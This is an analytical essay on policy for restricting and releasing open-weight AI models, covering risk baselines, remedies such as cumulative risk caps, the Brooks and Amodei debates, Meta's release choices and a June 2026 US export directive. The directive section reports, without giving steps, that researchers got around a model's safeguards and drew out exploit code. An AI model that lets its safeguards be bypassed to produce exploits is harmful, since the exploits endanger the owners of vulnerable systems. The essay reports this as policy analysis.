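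An absolute limit also binds only the developers who accept it. If the careful ones stop after the fourth release and the others keep releasing models, the risk can still reach 2.14, and all the best open-weight models will come from developers who ignored the limit. The careful developers may lose influence over how the technology develops, which is Anthropic's main argument for its rewrite.

Absolute risk is also difficult to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, which leaves little evidence for estimating their total probability. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors, but agree that a relative measure can be meaningful when the absolute one is very uncertain.

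This argument is correct for a model that adds nothing. It doesn't justify a 10% allowance or a ten-point margin, because both let a release make things worse. It also depends on rivals not changing their behaviour in response. If developers watch one another, a careful company's release may encourage another company to release its own model, and part of the later risk would then result from the careful company's decision.

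Comparison can raise standards as well as lower them. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Good existing systems set that standard, so it gets stricter as safety improves. If an AI developer may instead compare its model with the most dangerous one available, the standard can only get looser.

### Four ways to limit the erosion

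| Remedy | How it would apply to Heron | Main cost | Has anyone adopted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Reviewers also report the risk compared with 2023 | It is hard to estimate and sets no limit by itself | Anthropic, for one threshold |
| Cap on cumulative risk | Reviewers refuse any release that would take the total past the cap | Somebody has to measure the total and share it out | Apparently nobody |
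| Staying stricter than the rival | Heron keeps more protection than Plover | It demands little when the rival has almost no protection | OpenAI, for its own safeguards |
| No re-tiering by comparison | For listed hazards, reviewers ignore Plover | Some restrictions will achieve nothing | Anthropic, in part |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how reviewers could estimate a fixed baseline. Modellers take a scenario, such as a cyberattack, and estimate each step for attackers who don't use language models, drawing mainly on historical frequencies, past cases and incident reports. At least one specialist reviews the whole scenario. The modellers then work out how much language models add. Estimating the baseline will get harder as fewer people remember how attackers worked without AI. The method also works less well for loss of control, because that risk doesn't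 exist in a world without AI, which leaves no baseline to compare with.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a fixed baseline. The threshold is whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold doesn't change if a rival publishes a better model in 2026.

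A cap on cumulative risk would stop the series of releases directly, but a regulator would have to decide who gets to use the allowance. The example leaves room for four releases. If the regulator approves them in order of arrival, developers have a reason to hurry. The cap would also have to cover foreign developers to work. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget", with risk defined as expected harm over a given period, but its limits apply to the components of a single AI system, not to all downloadable models.

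Heron's reviewers could set a small cap of their own by treating the ten points as a total for the whole series of decisions. If they published Heron with an estimated lead of four points, they could publish the next restricted model only if it led Heron by no more than six. But an outside developer might then publish a model better than both. The reviewers would have to choose between resetting the count, which brings back the moving baseline, and keeping restrictions that no longer help.

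The rule that a company must stay stricter than its rival works well if every company follows it. A company can lower its safeguards towards a weaker rival's, but the rival can't then use this as an excuse to go lower, because the first company is still stricter. The rule fails when the rival is an open-weight model like Plover. People can remove Plover's safeguards, so almost any protection on Heron would count as stricter.

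The rule is stricter for publishing weights. A published Heron would be about as unprotected as Plover, so its developer couldn't publish it on the basis of comparison alone. The developer could still admit more approved holders or offer a filtered service. Honest users who need to run Heron on their own machines but don't qualify for approval would be unable to do so.

The strictest remedy is to list capabilities for which comparison with rivals can never justify relaxing restrictions, such as serious help with making a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A wrong comparison could be catastrophic for these hazards. A developer could still lower the tier if defences improved or if it removed the dangerous knowledge from the model. However, some restrictions would continue after they had stopped making any difference to the risk, and vaccine researchers would be among those harmed.

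Anthropic says it expects to maintain or improve its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. But those protections cover Anthropic's own services and the security of its weights, so they aren't a rule about publishing weights, and the company's board can change the policy.

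## Can temporary restrictions become permanent?

A restriction can outlast its reason because nobody ends it. There are plausible arguments that this will happen to restrictions on model weights, but little evidence so far that it has. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models overnight, then lifted the restriction 18 days later. Meta launched a closed model in April and published the weights of a version of it in October. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, but much of that gap would probably exist even without safety restrictions.

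### Why a restriction might outlast its reason

An official may have a personal reason to keep a restriction even when lifting it would do more good than harm. Suppose the official in charge of Heron lets the public download it, and someone uses it to shut down a town's water supply. Journalists will want to know who approved the release. If she keeps Heron restricted, a small water company may miss a flaw that Heron would have found, but nobody is likely to trace that to her decision.

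She may also demand proof that Heron is safe without saying what would count as proof. The developer can run more tests, but it can't meet a standard that nobody has stated. If the developer sells access to Heron, it may not want to argue, and it would gain even more from a rule that stopped rivals from publishing comparable weights.

| Reason a restriction might last | Evidence | Still only an argument |
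|---|---|---|
| Officials fear blame for harm more than for lost benefits | None specific to model weights | That this fear keeps weights restricted |
| Officials demand proof without a stated standard | Developers and governments lack agreed standards for some important decisions | That restrictions last longer as a result |
| Closed developers profit from restrictions | OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to closed models | That their interests prolong restrictions |

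A sunset rule would help with the official's caution, because the restriction would end unless someone defended it by a set date. It would help less with the missing standard, since she could keep renewing the restriction on equally vague grounds.

### Ben Brooks's case against waiting

In an August 2025 guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Ben Brooks argued that caution could keep open-weight models behind closed ones indefinitely. He noted that OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and, citing new safety concerns, suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. Brooks saw an unspoken consensus that companies would release weights only for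 models behind the frontier.

His reasoning implies a cycle:

1. People understand a model's risks least when it is at the frontier.
2. A company that wants to understand the risks first keeps its best model closed.
3. As people use that model, its risks become clearer, and publishing a model of similar ability starts to look safe.
4. By then the company has a better closed model, so the open one still trails.

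Restrictions can continue forever even if each one ends. Suppose Heron's developer publishes Heron in July, when it finishes a better model called Ibis, and publishes Ibis in January, when it finishes the next one. No model stays restricted for more than six months, but the public can never download the developer's best model.

A fixed legal limit could hold open models back more severely. Brooks describes efforts in several American states to make developers liable when other people misuse or modify their models, often with exemptions for cheap or small models. An open-weight developer whose model is too large or expensive for the exemption could face unpredictable liability for copies it can't control. A closed developer can comply more easily because it keeps control of its model. If open-weight developers chose to stay within the limit, it could hold their models back indefinitely, however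 far closed models advanced.

Brooks worries that businesses would then have to rent AI from a few large companies. Those businesses couldn't inspect the models for hidden faults, adapt them freely or keep their data entirely to themselves. He points out that developers had already shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. If necessary, he would accept a requirement for independent tests before release and a written explanation of the developer's decision.

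The commentary argues its case without measuring how much caution delays releases. It also relies on Brooks's claim that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, which is now outdated, at least for hacking. Within eight months of his writing that, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because the model could build working exploits. His default is also risky when a release can't be undone, because clear evidence of harm may arrive only after people have downloaded the weights.

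### Developers that publish near-frontier weights anyway

The consensus Brooks described never covered every developer. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models. In August 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* in The Straits Times described several Chinese open-weight models as rivals to the top American systems. The recent safety delays have lasted about two weeks.

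These developers still trail by months, and they would even if they published each model on the day they announced it, so caution can't explain much of the gap. A shortage of chips is a more likely cause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 company statement that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier but not past it. He has a commercial interest in restricting both chips and distillation, but his explanation fits the short delays better than Brooks's does.

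Brooks's argument therefore works better for individual American companies than for the world's open frontier. OpenAI can keep publishing only models that trail its own, and the public can still download something better from Z.ai, a Chinese company. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. But the open frontier now depends on whether a few companies keep publishing, and Brooks warned that companies might share expensive models only for a time.

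American policy hasn't followed his prediction either. He expected precautionary rules to burden open models most, but the White House exempted them from its voluntary safety review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). By late November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted the models themselves. Two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*. They also wanted more computing power for American companies that develop open-weight models. They objected to who makes the models, so a comparable American release might not change their minds.

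### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, amid reports that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) noted on the day the letter was published that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported that by 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI but still not Anthropic.

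The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control published copies and modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They argue that closed models aren't safe by default either, since attackers can breach them and outsiders can't always see when they fail. If everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect many people.

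Amodei replied three days later and agreed with much of this. He accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals. Both sides also want targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models.

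The signatories and Amodei disagree about who gains more from powerful open models. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that having more teams look for flaws means more get found and fixed. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while defences take years.

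The available evidence doesn't settle this, partly because the two sides have different threats in mind. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate the July attack supports the signatories on hacking. But it shows only that one skilled team benefited after a break-in, and is little evidence of whether small organisations can patch their systems before an attacker strikes. Amodei's worry is easier to defend for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software patch.

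Their remedies differ in timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and he would exempt less capable models. He would use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, for example by training a model in separable parts. He admits that testing would work only if it were global, which would require China's cooperation.

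Neither side explains how a restriction would end. The signatories don't say when a restriction stops being premature, and Amodei doesn't say what test result would let a developer publish. Under his proposal, a regulator could keep asking for further tests unless the law set a passing standard and a deadline.

Both sides also have a financial interest. Open-weight models let more companies build their own AI systems, which broadens demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of large developers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors. OpenAI has a similar business but signed the letter, so a company's main revenue source doesn't fully predict its position.

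### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was meant for selected defenders. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed the licence requirement described earlier.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive gave no details of the security concern. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown, so Americans could lawfully have kept their access. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

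The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could also write the exploit code.

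If this claim about marginal risk is right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep the reported ability from attackers. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its product back, so the claim needs independent confirmation. It also covers only what the researchers had extracted from Fable 5. A better way around the safeguards might have exposed hacking skills that weaker models didn't have.

The government relaxed the restriction in two steps:

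| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off |
| 26 June | Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 |

The first step covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic was training a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

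Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the Commerce Department's letter on lifting the restriction relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. The department also reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong people. The fact that other models could do the same things apparently wasn't the reason for its decision. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. The restriction was temporary, but some of the obligations that replaced it had no announced end date.

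Anthropic complained afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores each method on four criteria:

- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
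- how easily other people can find it.

Under the first criterion, the decision would include a comparison with rivals. A common scale could make the next restriction easier to challenge, but a government would still have to say what score justifies a restriction.

The directive's quick end doesn't show that restrictions on weights would also end quickly. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so the lost benefits were obvious, and more than 100 security researchers publicly objected, according to Baran. People who have never had Heron may not notice what they are missing. The directive also concerned models that Anthropic ran as a service, and Khawam asks whether access to such a model legally counts as an export. If officials restored access too early, they could order Anthropic to suspend it again, but they couldn't recall published weights. That is a good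 reason to take longer over weights, but an overcautious official could also use it to justify needless delay.

### How openness thresholds change a developer's choice

Weights can also stay private after a restriction ends, because the developer may prefer not to release them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to examine this choice. It models a law like the EU AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some duties, so the penalty falls on developers that stay closed. A safety rule that restricts weights would instead penalise publication.

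The game has two players. A developer has built a general model with performance α₀, and a specialist may improve it for a particular use, such as medicine. They first bargain over δ, the developer's share of revenue from closed access. The developer then chooses an openness level ω from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). If ω is below the regulator's threshold θ, the developer pays a penalty p. Finally, the specialist raises the model's performance to

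α₁ = α₀ + ω × [1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2

where c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. Greater openness makes improvements cheaper. The developer's payoff is

[εω + δ(1 − ω)] × α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

with p counted only when ω is below θ. Here ε is the value of a good reputation for openness. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, and the term after it is the cost of running it for customers.

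The table shows one case, with α₀ = 1, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01. It uses δ = 1 because Qiu and colleagues find that a penalty can move the bargain towards giving the developer all the closed revenue.

| Threshold θ | Penalty p | Payoff if it meets the threshold | Payoff if it stays closed | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.49 | Stay closed and pay |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.09 | Open to 0.5 |
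| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.09 | Stay closed and pay |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.57 | −0.11 | Withdraw the model |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 without raising the penalty makes the developer less open, because meeting the stricter standard costs more than paying the penalty. Raising the penalty as well drives the model off the market. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators have to set the threshold and penalty together, and that the right combination depends on how good the model is at the start.

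With no penalty, the developer in this example earns 0.99 by staying closed and 0.14 by opening to 0.5. In the theory, better models also tend to stay closed, because their developers can earn a lot without a specialist's help. A lasting gap between open and closed models could therefore arise without any safety restriction, and lifting a restriction might not close the gap.

The theory leaves out several things that matter for a decision about Heron. It treats openness as a single number, assumes particular cost formulas, and doesn't count harm from misuse. It also includes only one general-purpose developer, so it can't account for Plover reducing what Heron earns. Qiu and colleagues suggest adding competing developers in later work.

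### Meta's return to open weights

Meta's policy changes fit this commercial account fairly well. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open release as a way to spread AI's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta also had less to lose than its rivals because it had no large cloud business through which to sell AI (NZ Herald, *Meta releases open source AI model*). In April 2025 Zuckerberg still said the goal was to build the world's leading AI and make it open source (NDTV, *Meta Launches Llama 4*, 2025).

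A year later, Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, after setting up a costly new laboratory to catch up with its rivals. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and The Next Web (2026) took this as Meta presenting the closure as temporary. Meta apparently set no date, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the change was a delay or permanent.

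On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The promised release came just over nine weeks later, on 15 October, when Meta published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that Meta said the model met its own release criteria. Meta called it the most powerful open-weight model any American company had released.

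Muse Spark had been closed for just over six months when Meta decided to open it, which is evidence that closure doesn't always last. But Meta didn't need a regulator's approval, and it had a commercial reason to reopen because Chinese developers were leading the market for open-weight models.

But Meta still kept its best model closed. A few days before it published Muse Spark Open, it announced a newer closed model that it described as a rival to the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*. OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5 two days apart in 2025, and Brooks cited the pair as an example of companies publishing weights only for models behind the frontier.
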